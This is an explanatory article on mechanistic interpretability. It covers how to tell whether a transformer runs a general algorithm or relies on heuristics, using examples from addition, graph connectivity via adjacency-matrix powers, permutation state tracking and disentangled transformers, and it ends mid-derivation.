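# Separating Algorithmic from Heuristic Computation in Transformers

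## What it means for a transformer to run an algorithm or a heuristic

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the digits of a sum, and produces predictions from it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use a version of it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, in small steps until it answers a set of examples correctly. Training does not specify how the network must compute those answers. A transformer that adds numbers correctly may have learned a general procedure for addition or shortcuts that happen to work on the sums in its training data. Its answers can look the same in both cases until it is tested on a different kind of sum. Telling the two cases apart is a problem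 for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

### How a transformer computes

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each token. The original design, by Vaswani and colleagues, used vectors of 512 numbers. It added a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position in the sequence, while many current models encode position later, during attention.

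From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward. Each computes something from the current vector and adds its result back. With $x$ for the stream, one layer does the following:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

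*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives this form. This form leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that matters for stable training and that interpretability work often sets aside. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each possible answer.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of the positions it may draw on, and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head's result is the sum of the values under those weights:

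$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attention head does two separable jobs. Its queries and keys determine which positions it copies from, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies and where in the residual stream it writes the result.

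The feed-forward block works on each position alone. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix: $\max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$. The intermediate numbers are the block's neurons, and the 2017 model had 2,048 of them per layer.

A toy example shows how a head and a feed-forward block read from and write to the stream. Suppose the digits 7 and 5 each have a stream of three entries, (7, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0), with positional information left out. At the second position, a head's query matches the first position's key closely enough that almost all the attention weight goes there. The head's value matrix reads the first entry and its output matrix writes to the second, so the head adds (0, 7, 0) and the stream at the second position becomes (5, 7, 0). A feed-forward block then reads both digits, $a$ and $b$,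 with two neurons, $\max(0, a+b-9)$ and $\max(0, a+b-10)$. Their outputs are 3 and 2, and the block writes the difference, 1, into the third entry. For any two digits, this difference is 1 if they add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. The stream is now (5, 7, 1), and its last entry is a carry that any later layer can use.

### Algorithm, heuristic and memorised lookup

Children learn to add two-digit numbers in columns by adding the units, carrying a one if the sum is ten or more, then adding the tens and the carry. This is an algorithm, meaning a single procedure that gives the right answer on every input of the task up to a stated size or depth. The definition includes this limit because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so can take only a limited number of steps in sequence.

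A heuristic is a rule that is right on many training inputs because of a statistical regularity, and that fails where the regularity is absent. Adding each column and forgetting the carry is one. If all units digits are equally likely, this rule is right on 55% of two-digit sums, and on a worksheet whose sums never carry it is right every time. A memorised lookup stores the answers to individual training examples and has no answer for anything else. Suppose a worksheet contains 42 + 25 and many other sums that need no carry, but neither of the other two sums in this table:

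| Sum | Column addition | Columns without the carry | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 + 25, on the worksheet | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 31 + 46, new, no carry | 77 | 77 | none |
| 47 + 25, new, with a carry | 72 | 62 | none |

Heuristics can also work together. One rule might place an answer in the seventies and another might fix its last digit at 2, giving 72 without column addition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics" of roughly this kind.

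A lookup table can meet the definition of an algorithm. For adding two-digit numbers, a table with the answers for all 8,100 ordered pairs is right on every input. More generally, one could call any neural network an algorithm, since its matrices specify a sequence of operations. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026), a paper on the formal definition of algorithms, addresses this problem with a condition on size. A program $P$ admits a succinct algorithm $A$ if $P$ implements $A$ and $\text{size}(A) \leq f(\text{size}(P))$, where $f(n)$ becomes negligible next to $n$ as $n$ grows. Going from two-digit to three-digit addition increases the table from 8,100 entries to 810,000, while the instructions for column addition stay the same. The paper also suggests that one should not expect a succinct description for weights in general, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims to have found an algorithm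 in a trained model.

### Why a perfect score on held-out data does not settle the matter

The usual check on a trained model is to split the available data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This catches a pure lookup if the test examples don't also occur in the training set, though they could easily do so when there are only 8,100 possible sums and the training set is large. It cannot catch a heuristic that matches the algorithm across the whole training distribution, because both parts of the data share the regularity the heuristic relies on. For example, if no sum on the worksheet involves a carry, no test sum will either. The check can also miss a heuristic that only nearly matches the algorithm. If the two differ on one input in 10,000, a test of 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of including none of the inputs on which they differ.

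*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit such data, based on shape, the number of white pixels, or location. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes moved, so it had used location. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". Tasks with a mathematical definition mostly avoid this problem, which is one reason to study the question on sums, sorting or graphs before ordinary language.

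For transformers, the clearest evidence comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues trained 270 small models to label strings of brackets as true or false, using a million examples chosen so that two rules always gave the same label. Under one rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires correct nesting, so that no bracket closes before it has opened. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The models were then tested on 1,000 strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested. Some models labelled nearly all of them true, others labelled most of them false, and a small group labelled them according to the first symbol alone. This last result is the most troubling for anyone who relies on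 held-out scores. The first-symbol rule mislabels half of the false strings in the training distribution, so these models cannot have been following it there, and it appeared only on the unfamiliar strings.

Similar results also appear outside toy problems. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They tested systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and in every application they found that arbitrary choices such as the random seed did not change held-out performance but did change behaviour on specially designed inputs. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of a shortcut that improves the score, as when a skin lesion classifier relied on ink that doctors had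 drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Better data would remove the advantage of using the ink. When training is underspecified, the shortcut may offer no advantage, and a procedure that can find the algorithm may still return something else.

Two recent studies illustrate that high accuracy on some inputs doesn't show that a transformer has learned a general algorithm. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) describes a training set in which two lengths in every sequence are equal, so a rule that uses only position reaches 100% training accuracy but must fail once the lengths differ. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) report models that are almost perfect on held-out random graphs but score close to zero on graphs made of two separate chains.

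### Channels, and how the residual stream hides them

If two explanations fit a model's outputs on familiar data equally well, the evidence to distinguish them has to come from unfamiliar data or from inside the model. Looking inside is easier when the algorithm and the heuristic occupy different parts of the model. A channel is a part of a model's weights or activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) whose contribution a researcher can measure or remove on its own. Ye and colleagues use the word in this sense when they describe an "algorithmic channel" and a "heuristic channel" in a model's weights. Elhage and colleagues use it more broadly, describing the whole residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

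Channels in the narrower sense are hard to see in an ordinary residual stream because the stream is a sum. Suppose one block writes (3, 1) and another writes (−1, 2). The stream then holds (2, 3), but infinitely many other pairs of vectors have the same total. A researcher can record each block's output before the addition, but the next block receives only the total, and if that block is non-linear, its response to the total need not equal the sum of its responses to the parts. A single block's output may also mix algorithm and heuristic, and recording that output separately then helps little.

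Summing the blocks' outputs would do no harm if each block wrote to its own part of the stream. Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can write to subspaces that do not overlap, since a head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. But a feed-forward layer commonly has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the neurons upstream outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one, and much of what they write has to share dimensions. There is also no reason to expect a single entry of the vector to mean something, as it does in the toy adder, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

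One remedy is to change the architecture so that each layer appends its output to the stream as new entries. In the small example, the stream would then hold (3, 1, −1, 2), and both contributions could still be read separately. These models are called disentangled transformers, and Ye and colleagues use them because their paths for reading and writing can be traced. The drawback is that the vector gets longer with every layer.

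### Tools and the order of work

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity, such as whether an addition requires a carry, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it does not show that the model depends on the information.

Ablation removes a component by overwriting its output with zeros or with its average over a dataset, then measures how much worse the model performs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

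In activation patching, a researcher saves an activation from a model's run on one input and writes it over the corresponding activation in a run on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher copies activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checks how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

An out-of-distribution test scores a model on inputs that are rare or absent in the training distribution. It is most informative when the candidate rules give different answers, as column addition and the carry-free shortcut do for 47 + 25.

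The toy adder shows how these tools differ in strength. A probe on the third entry of its stream would read the carry perfectly even if no later layer used that entry, in which case ablating the entry would not change the answer. Patching allows a more specific prediction. If a complete adder uses the carry, copying it from a run on 47 + 25 into a run on 41 + 25 should change the answer from 66 to 76. Zhang and colleagues rate the causal evidence from probes as weak and that from ablation and patching as strong, but warn that interventions are resource-intensive and can produce artefacts.

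These limits suggest an order of work. The investigator first states the competing explanations and what each predicts, because a large network contains enough material to support almost any explanation devised afterwards. The second step is to obtain channels, either by using an architecture that keeps them separate or by splitting the weights or activations of an ordinary model. The third is to measure the channels. Measurement alone is only screening, because a component with large activations may, as Zhang and colleagues observe, have no effect if a later layer cancels it. The fourth step is to intervene on a channel to test whether the model's answers depend on it. Even a clean patching result holds only for the kinds of prompt used in the experiment, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, so the investigator finally runs the model on inputs where the explanations disagree and compares its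 answers with the original predictions.

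## Writing down the competing explanations before looking inside

The first step in stating the competing explanations is to choose a task. Ye and colleagues chose graph connectivity for three reasons that also apply when choosing other tasks. First, it has an undisputed algorithm. Second, theory shows that a transformer with enough layers can carry out that algorithm, so a failure to learn it needs some other explanation. Third, some simple rules agree with the algorithm on typical inputs but fail on specially built ones.

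The investigator then writes each explanation as a formula or short program, precise enough that anyone can work out its answers by hand. "The model understands graphs" and "the model relies on surface cues" are too vague, because almost any result would fit either one.

### Graph connectivity

A graph is a set of nodes with edges that join some pairs of them, like stations and the tracks between them. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other. The task is to decide whether each pair of nodes is connected, given only the edges.

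The model receives the graph as an adjacency matrix $A$, a table with one row and one column for each of the $n$ nodes. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 if none does. Ye and colleagues also put a 1 in every diagonal entry, as if each node had an edge to itself (a self-loop). For a chain of three nodes, a–b–c, the matrix and its square are:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1\\2&3&2\\1&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

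The entries of $A^2$ count walks of two steps. In the sum $(A^2)_{ij}=\sum_k A_{ik}A_{kj}$, each term is 1 if there is a step from $i$ to $k$ and one from $k$ to $j$, and 0 otherwise. The entry for a and c is 1, for the walk a→b→c. The entry for a and b is 2, for the walks a→a→b and a→b→b, because staying in place counts as a step. Multiplying by $A$ again extends every walk by one step, so the entries of $A^k$ count walks of $k$ steps.

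The self-loops matter because they let a walk use up spare steps by waiting. Without them, $A^2$ would have a zero for the neighbours a and b, since no walk of exactly two moves leads from one to the other. With them, $(A^k)_{ij}$ is positive exactly when the shortest path from $i$ to $j$ has at most $k$ steps. A shortest path never visits a node twice, so it has fewer than $n$ steps, and the $n$th power settles every pair:

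$$R_{ij}=1 \text{ if } (A^n)_{ij}>0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

This is the algorithmic explanation. A real transformer has to stop at a lower power, which depends on its number of layers.

The heuristic explanation uses only each node's degree (its number of neighbours) and treats two nodes as connected if both have a high degree. To give definite answers, it needs a threshold, such as three neighbours each. The training data make this rule attractive because two nodes with many neighbours are very likely to be connected. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues used random graphs with 20 nodes in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08, so a node had about 1.5 neighbours on average. In a very large random graph with that average, one component contains about 60% of the nodes. A node with one neighbour has roughly a 40% chance of lying outside that component, but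 a node with three neighbours has only about a 6% chance.

The rule would still miss many connected pairs whose nodes have few neighbours, so it cannot explain an almost perfect score by itself. A more plausible alternative to the algorithm is a mixture that follows short paths and uses degrees for nodes further apart. Ye and colleagues find such mixtures in trained models.

A graph made of two separate cliques shows the disagreement most clearly. A clique is a group of nodes in which every node has an edge to every other. With two cliques of four nodes, and $J$ for the 4 × 4 matrix of ones, the powers are easy to write down because $J^2=4J$:

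$$A=\begin{pmatrix}J&0\\0&J\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^k=4^{k-1}\begin{pmatrix}J&0\\0&J\end{pmatrix}$$

The zero blocks stay zero at every power, so the algorithm never connects the two cliques. But every node has three neighbours, so under the heuristic all 28 pairs count as connected, including the 16 pairs with one node in each clique. Other graphs bring out other errors:

| Graph | Connected pairs | Found by matrix powers | Predicted by "both have three or more neighbours" |
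|---|---|---|---|
| Two cliques of four nodes | 12 of 28 | 12 | 28 |
| Two chains of ten nodes | 90 of 190 | 90 | 0 |
| One ring of eight nodes | 28 of 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Two rings of four nodes | 12 of 28 | 12 | 0 |

The two ring graphs test all heuristics based only on node degrees at once, so changing a heuristic's threshold after seeing the results can't rescue it. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, so any such heuristic must give the same answer for every pair of nodes in both graphs, whatever its threshold, and must therefore be wrong on one of them.

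Test graphs also have to be solvable by the algorithm in a model of the given depth. Ye and colleagues tested two-layer models on two chains of ten nodes each, where the longest path has nine steps, the limit they derive for a simplified two-layer transformer. On longer chains, even a model that had learned the algorithm would fail, so the test would be uninformative.

### Two procedures with the same answers

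Some competing explanations predict the same answer for every input, so the model's answers cannot be used to tell them apart. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines such a case. The model receives a row of objects and a sequence of rearrangements, and has to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement. This is a simple form of state tracking, which means keeping up with a situation known only through its changes, as when someone follows a chess game from the list of moves. The task is a fair stand-in for harder problems because a 1986 result showed that a wide class of state-tracking tasks, including evaluating logical expressions, can be translated into rearrangements of five objects.

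Take the row ABC and four swaps: the first two objects, the last two, the first two again, and the last two again. Applying them in order gives BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. We can also combine the swaps in pairs before applying them. The first two swaps together move the front object to the back, and so do the last two swaps. Doing this twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB. This works because composition is associative, meaning the grouping makes no difference: $a_0a_1a_2a_3=(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$.

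The associative procedure uses this grouping to save layers. Let $h_{t,l}$ be what the model stores at position $t$ after layer $l$, beginning with the rearrangement itself, $h_{t,0}=a_t$. Each layer then combines two neighbouring blocks:

$$h_{t,l}=h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\;h_{t,\,l-1}$$

After one layer, a position holds the combined effect of the last two rearrangements, after two layers the last four, and after three the last eight. Once this span reaches back to the start of the sequence, the position holds the finished state, and later layers pass it on. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements.

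The parity-associative procedure first finds part of the answer, the parity of the whole sequence. Every rearrangement is equivalent to a series of swaps and is odd or even depending on the number of swaps. The parity of the sequence depends only on how many of its rearrangements are odd, so a model can find it in a fixed number of layers by counting them, without working out the order. The example has four swaps, so the final order must be one of the three even ones, ABC, BCA or CAB. The model keeps this parity in one part of its activations. In another part, it works out the remaining information by combining blocks, as in the associative procedure, and it puts the two together at the end.

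Li, Guo and Andreas also wrote down two other candidates. A sequential procedure would update the state by one rearrangement per layer, and a parallel one would compute the whole answer in a fixed number of layers. They then worked out what a probe should find in each case, with sequences of up to $T$ rearrangements:

| Procedure | Share of states a probe can read after layer $l$ | When a probe can read parity |
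|---|---|---|
| Sequential | about $l/T$ | along with the state, if at all |
| Parallel | all, after a fixed number of layers | after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | about $2^l/T$ | along with the state, if at all |
| Parity-associative | about $2^l/T$ | after a fixed number of layers, before most states |

Language models trained on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects matched either the associative or the parity-associative predictions. They showed no sign of the sequential or the parallel procedure. Training runs that differed only in the order of the examples could end with different procedures.

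Pairs of inputs separate the explanations more sharply. Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which also changed the final order. They then patched activations for the early positions at one layer from the original run into the altered one, and checked whether the original answer came back. Whether the two final orders had the same parity made no difference in associative models but a large difference in parity-associative ones. When the parities matched, parity-associative models gave results like those of associative models. When the parities differed, patching after roughly the third to fifth layer produced answers with the wrong parity, because the last position had already stored the parity of the altered sequence.

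Testing on long sequences distinguishes the procedures without any intervention. Both kinds of model are almost always right up to about the training length, and then their accuracy drops steeply. The difference shows only when parity is scored separately from the whole answer. In associative models the order and its parity go wrong at the same length, while in parity-associative models the parity is still right at lengths where the order is already wrong.

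Li, Guo and Andreas call parity a heuristic, but unlike the degree rule, it never gives a false answer and does not depend on any regularity in the training data. It is incomplete, since it leaves three possible orders for three objects and 60 for five. These models are more likely to fail at the step that supplies the missing information, which Li, Guo and Andreas suspect rests on a brittle mechanism, perhaps partly memorised. They also warn that matching a procedure's predicted pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be using that procedure. A third procedure that nobody has written down could produce the same pattern.

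### Whether networks contain anything but heuristics

One objection to this approach is that the contrast between algorithms and heuristics is an illusion. The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposes that a neural network is best understood as a large collection of heuristics, and that it generalises by combining them in ways that did not occur in training. Its author accepts that language models may search or plan, but expects heuristics to implement the searching and planning. The author also suggests, with less confidence, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence.

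Some of the evidence comes from OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports that the model works out the state of the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area, although the researchers could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues found similar evidence in their work on arithmetic. The proponent of the hypothesis admits that such evidence is skewed, because simple rules are easier to find in a network than complicated structures.

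The post defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from the training data, such as a logical test or a lookup. A heuristic under this definition can always be right. The two neurons that compute a carry in the toy adder would count as heuristics, although together they are right for every pair of digits. A network could therefore consist entirely of heuristics under this definition and still run an algorithm.

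Commenters on the post also objected that the hypothesis cannot be false, because one can break any computation down into simple functions if the bag is large enough. The author conceded this and claimed only that people would be able to understand the breakdown. One commenter replied that this doesn't follow either, because a computer built from millions of logic gates is not easy to understand even though each gate is. The same commenter suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable, such as requiring that each heuristic depend on fewer than five others in earlier layers. The author preferred to wait for more experiments before committing to any limit.

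Another exchange was about shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Language models decode a shift of 13 unusually well, which memorisation could explain, since 13 is by far the most common shift in online text. But they also do better on small shifts than on large ones. A commenter took this as evidence of a step-by-step procedure that makes more errors the more steps it needs. The author replied that a heuristic for moving one letter along, which the model can repeat only a limited number of times, would produce the same result. By then they nearly agreed on the mechanism but still differed over what to call it.

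The most useful reply came in the discussion of OthelloGPT and borrows an idea from the theory of circuits. A circuit that adds numbers quickly checks many conditions at once instead of working through the columns in order. For example, it checks whether the units produce a carry and the tens pass it on to the hundreds. Seen one at a time, these checks look like unrelated rules. There are 55 of them for ten-digit numbers and 5,050 for hundred-digit numbers, but one sentence describes them all: a carry enters a column if the digits in some column to its right add up to ten or more and the digits in every column between add up to at least nine. Complexity theorists call a family of circuits uniform if a single program can produce the circuit for every input size. On this view, an algorithm is a short description that yields the right circuit at each size, which a mere list of local rules lacks.

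*Mathematical Informatics* similarly requires an algorithm to be much smaller than the program that implements it. The idea also explains why finding a lookup inside a network proves little. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that a transformer can solve a compound state-tracking task with one block of layers for each component. Feed-forward networks that work as finite lookup tables link the blocks, but the whole construction is still a general procedure for the task.

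Uniformity has limits as a test. It is a property of a family rather than of a single trained network, so an investigator needs either a model that accepts inputs of many lengths or several models trained at different sizes. The question is harder to settle for OthelloGPT, which plays on a board of one size. One commenter thought that a collection of local rules might even be close to the best solution available to that architecture. Uniformity also doesn't rule out the degree heuristic, since "both nodes have at least three neighbours" is a short description that applies to graphs of any size. That rule fails because it gives wrong answers. A claim to have found an algorithm therefore needs evidence that one compact procedure accounts for the computation and that this procedure is correct.

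### What a verdict has to name

Whether a rule is correct depends on which inputs it has to handle. If every node in a 20-node graph has at least ten neighbours, any two nodes without an edge between them must share a neighbour, because both have at least ten neighbours among the other 18 nodes. Every such graph is therefore connected, and the three-neighbour rule gives the right answer for every pair. The rule is exact on these dense graphs, but the same computation is only a heuristic on sparse random graphs.

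The verdict also depends on which algorithm is tested. Connectivity can be computed correctly without matrix powers, for example by giving each node a different number and repeatedly replacing each number with the lowest among the node and its neighbours, until connected nodes share the same number. A model that worked this way could fail every test for matrix powers without relying on a heuristic.

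A verdict should name the task, the algorithm and the range of inputs, so that others can test it. An example is "This model decides connectivity by taking powers of the adjacency matrix, on 20-node graphs whose shortest paths have at most nine steps." A single graph in that range could refute this claim. For the associative models of Li, Guo and Andreas, the range would be sequences up to roughly the training length of 100, where their accuracy begins to collapse.

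## The disentangled transformer and its two channels

Ye and colleagues prove their connectivity results for a disentangled transformer, whose layers append their outputs to the residual stream instead of adding them. For this model, they can calculate exactly how much each additional layer extends the longest path it can follow, and they can divide its weights into one part that follows edges and another that only counts them.

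### The architecture and its origin

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, wanted to train transformers they could convert into readable code. They needed to know which entries of the stream held which information, so they gave each attention head its own entries to write to. They took this idea from Tracr, a compiler that turns hand-written programs into transformer weights. Each head copies a single variable, such as the previous token, so every head lengthens the stream by the same small amount. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) uses the same design.

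Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, turned the idea into a general definition of a disentangled transformer. In their version, a head copies the whole stream, so with one head per layer the stream doubles in length at every layer. They also merged the query and key matrices into one, since attention scores depend only on their product, and absorbed the value matrices into the final output matrix.

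Their models were trained to predict sequences in which a symbol could depend on one earlier symbol, according to a hidden dependency graph. After training, nearly all the weights of a two-layer model were small outside three blocks. One block had become the adjacency matrix of the hidden graph, and the other two were close to identity matrices, so the learned structure was visible in the weights.

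Ye and colleagues adapt the design to graphs. Each of the $n$ nodes is one position in the sequence, and the stream is a table with one row per node. It starts as two $n \times n$ blocks side by side, the identity matrix $I$, which tells the nodes apart, and the adjacency matrix $A$, which lists each node's neighbours. Layer $\ell$ has one learned matrix, $W_\ell$, and appends its output to the table:

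$$h_0=[\,I \mid A\,],\qquad h_\ell=[\,h_{\ell-1}\mid \text{Attn}(h_{\ell-1})\,],\qquad \text{Attn}(h)=\tfrac{1}{n}\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(hW_\ell h^{\top}\right)h$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, the model cuts the table into its $n \times n$ blocks and adds them up to get one score for each pair of nodes. A positive score means "connected". The model has no feed-forward blocks and no learned output matrix, so everything it learns is in the attention matrices. A two-layer model for 24 nodes ends with eight blocks, or 192 numbers per node, and a three-layer model for 64 nodes ends with 1,024 per node.

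Using ReLU instead of softmax makes exact answers possible. Softmax gives every position some positive weight, so nodes in separate parts of a graph would always exchange a little information. With ReLU, the weight between two nodes can be exactly zero.

### One layer on a short path

In a single layer whose matrix $W_1$ is the identity, the attention score of two nodes is the dot product of their rows, so the matrix of scores is $I+A^2$. On the path a–b–c–d, node a has scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for a, b, c and d. Its score for c is positive because they share the neighbour b, and its score for d is zero because they share none.

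The layer divides these scores by four and uses them as weights to mix the rows. Node a therefore receives three quarters of its own row, half of b's and a quarter of c's. Because c's row lists d as a neighbour, a now has a quarter in the column for d. A single layer thus covers three steps. The attention score covers the two steps from a through b to c, and the row that a copies from c adds the step from c to d.

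In matrix form, the layer appends $(I+A^2)/n$ and $(A+A^3)/n$, and the sum of all four blocks is:

$$Z = I + A + \tfrac{1}{n}\left(I + A + A^2 + A^3\right)$$

Only $A^3$ has a positive entry for a and d, for the walk a→b→c→d. Adding a fifth node to the path creates a pair that is four steps apart and that no term in the formula can reach:

| Score of node a with | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
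| Path of four nodes | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 | – |
| Path of five nodes | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

On the path of five, the model therefore gives the wrong answer for a and e and the right one for all other pairs.

### How far a model of a given depth can reach

Each further layer works the same way and triples the reach. If every node's row covers all nodes within $r$ steps, two nodes up to $2r$ steps apart have a positive attention score, because some node is within $r$ steps of both. Copying a row then adds another $r$ steps. Algebraically, a block that contains $A^m$ leads to a new block that contains $A^m A^m A^m = A^{3m}$. The reach is one step at the start, three after one layer, nine after two and 27 after three. The associative procedure for state tracking also combines the results of earlier layers, but its span only doubles with each layer.

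The diameter of a graph is the largest number of steps on the shortest path between any two connected nodes. For a disconnected graph, Ye and colleagues use the largest diameter among its components, though many textbooks call the diameter infinite. With identity weights in all $L$ layers, the output is a sum of powers of $A$ up to $A^{3^L}$, all with positive coefficients. It is positive exactly for the pairs at most $3^L$ steps apart, so the model is correct on every pair in any graph whose diameter is at most $3^L$. Seven layers would be enough for a chain of 1,000 steps.

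This only tells us which scores are positive, and they can be very small. In a graph of two ten-node chains, the ends of a chain are nine steps apart, and a two-layer model with identity weights gives them a score of $1/n^4$, or 1/160,000. The score would rise to 13.5 if the weights were 30 times the identity in the first layer and 80 times in the second. The scales on Ye and colleagues' plots suggest that the weights of a trained two-layer model do grow to about those sizes.

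Ye and colleagues also prove that no other choice of non-negative weights does better. For any such choice, the model makes a mistake on some graph of diameter $3^L+1$. They call $3^L$ the model's capacity. Their proof distinguishes models that at some point link nodes in separate components from models that never do.

If some layer gives a positive attention score to two nodes with no path between them, non-negative weights prevent any later layer from cancelling that score. The score also reaches the output, because the first block of the stream is the identity matrix and each layer therefore appends a copy of its own scores. The entries that produced the score involve at most $4\cdot 3^{L-1}$ nodes. One can build a new graph by keeping only the edges among those nodes and joining $3^L+2$ of the unused nodes into a chain. This graph has a diameter of $3^L+1$, and the model still gives the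 two unconnected nodes a positive score.

A model that never links separate components can link nodes only within a limited distance. Ye and colleagues first imagine running it on a graph without edges. Every column of the stream is then non-zero in at most one row, so they can label the column with that row's node. On any other graph, a positive entry in row $i$ of a column labelled $j$ means that information about $j$ has reached $i$. To obtain such an entry from a new layer, $i$ must attend to some node $k$ that already has one. It can attend to $k$ only if information about some node has reached both $i$ and $k$, since otherwise the same weights would link separate components in some other graph. The route from $i$ to $j$ therefore consists of three stretches, each no longer than the reach of the previous layer. In the example, these stretches ran from a to b, b to c and c to d.

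The proof requires at least $\tfrac{7}{3}\cdot 3^L+2$ nodes to fit both the mistake and the chain, which is 9 nodes for one layer, 23 for two and 65 for three. It also assumes non-negative weights, because a negative weight could cancel an earlier mistake. Whether a model with negative weights could exceed $3^L$ remains open.

Ye and colleagues tested the limit on trained models whose weights could become negative. They trained a two-layer model on random graphs with 24 nodes (their appendix gives 20) and a three-layer model on random graphs with 64 nodes, using a billion graphs for each. On held-out graphs, they measured the longest distance up to which each model was right about at least 99% of pairs. This distance settled at nine steps for the two-layer model and 27 for the three-layer model, as the theory predicts, even though 64 nodes is one fewer than the proof requires.

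A high score at short distances proves little in this test, because all pairs joined by a path are connected and a model that called everything connected would pass at every distance. The distance at which the models stop being reliable is stronger evidence. A procedure that triples its reach with every layer must break down after nine steps in one model and 27 in the other, but a rule based on degrees would not be expected to. An ordinary two-layer transformer also stopped being reliable after nine steps, although Ye and colleagues lowered the threshold to 95% for that model.

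### Splitting the weights by renumbering the nodes

The capacity result gives one set of weights that computes connectivity, but training might produce others. To describe all the possibilities, Ye and colleagues use a symmetry of the task. The nodes are numbered arbitrarily, so renumbering them should only renumber the answer. If the graph $A$ has the answer $R$, and $P$ is the matrix that renumbers the nodes, then the graph $PAP^\top$ should have the answer $PRP^\top$.

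A weight matrix has one $n \times n$ block for every pair of blocks in the stream. In layer 1, the stream consists of $I$ and $A$, so $W_1$ has four blocks. The lower right block, which pairs $A$ with $A$, determines how the neighbours of $i$ and $k$ affect how much $i$ attends to $k$. Its entry in row $s$ and column $t$ contributes whenever $s$ is a neighbour of $i$ and $t$ is a neighbour of $k$. A diagonal entry therefore contributes when $i$ and $k$ share a neighbour. An off-diagonal entry pairs two different nodes, which may have no path between them.

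Suppose now that each layer respects renumbering. Then no node can get special treatment, and every block must look the same after any reshuffling of the nodes. Exchanging two nodes exchanges their diagonal entries, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. Some reshuffling turns any pair of different nodes into any other such pair, so all the off-diagonal entries must be equal too. That leaves two numbers per block. With three nodes, a block might look like this, where $J$ is again the matrix of ones:

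$$\begin{pmatrix}5&2&2\\2&5&2\\2&2&5\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}+2\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}=3I+2J$$

Collecting the coefficients of $I$ from all the blocks into one small table, $A_\ell$, and those of $J$ into another, $B_\ell$, gives the general form:

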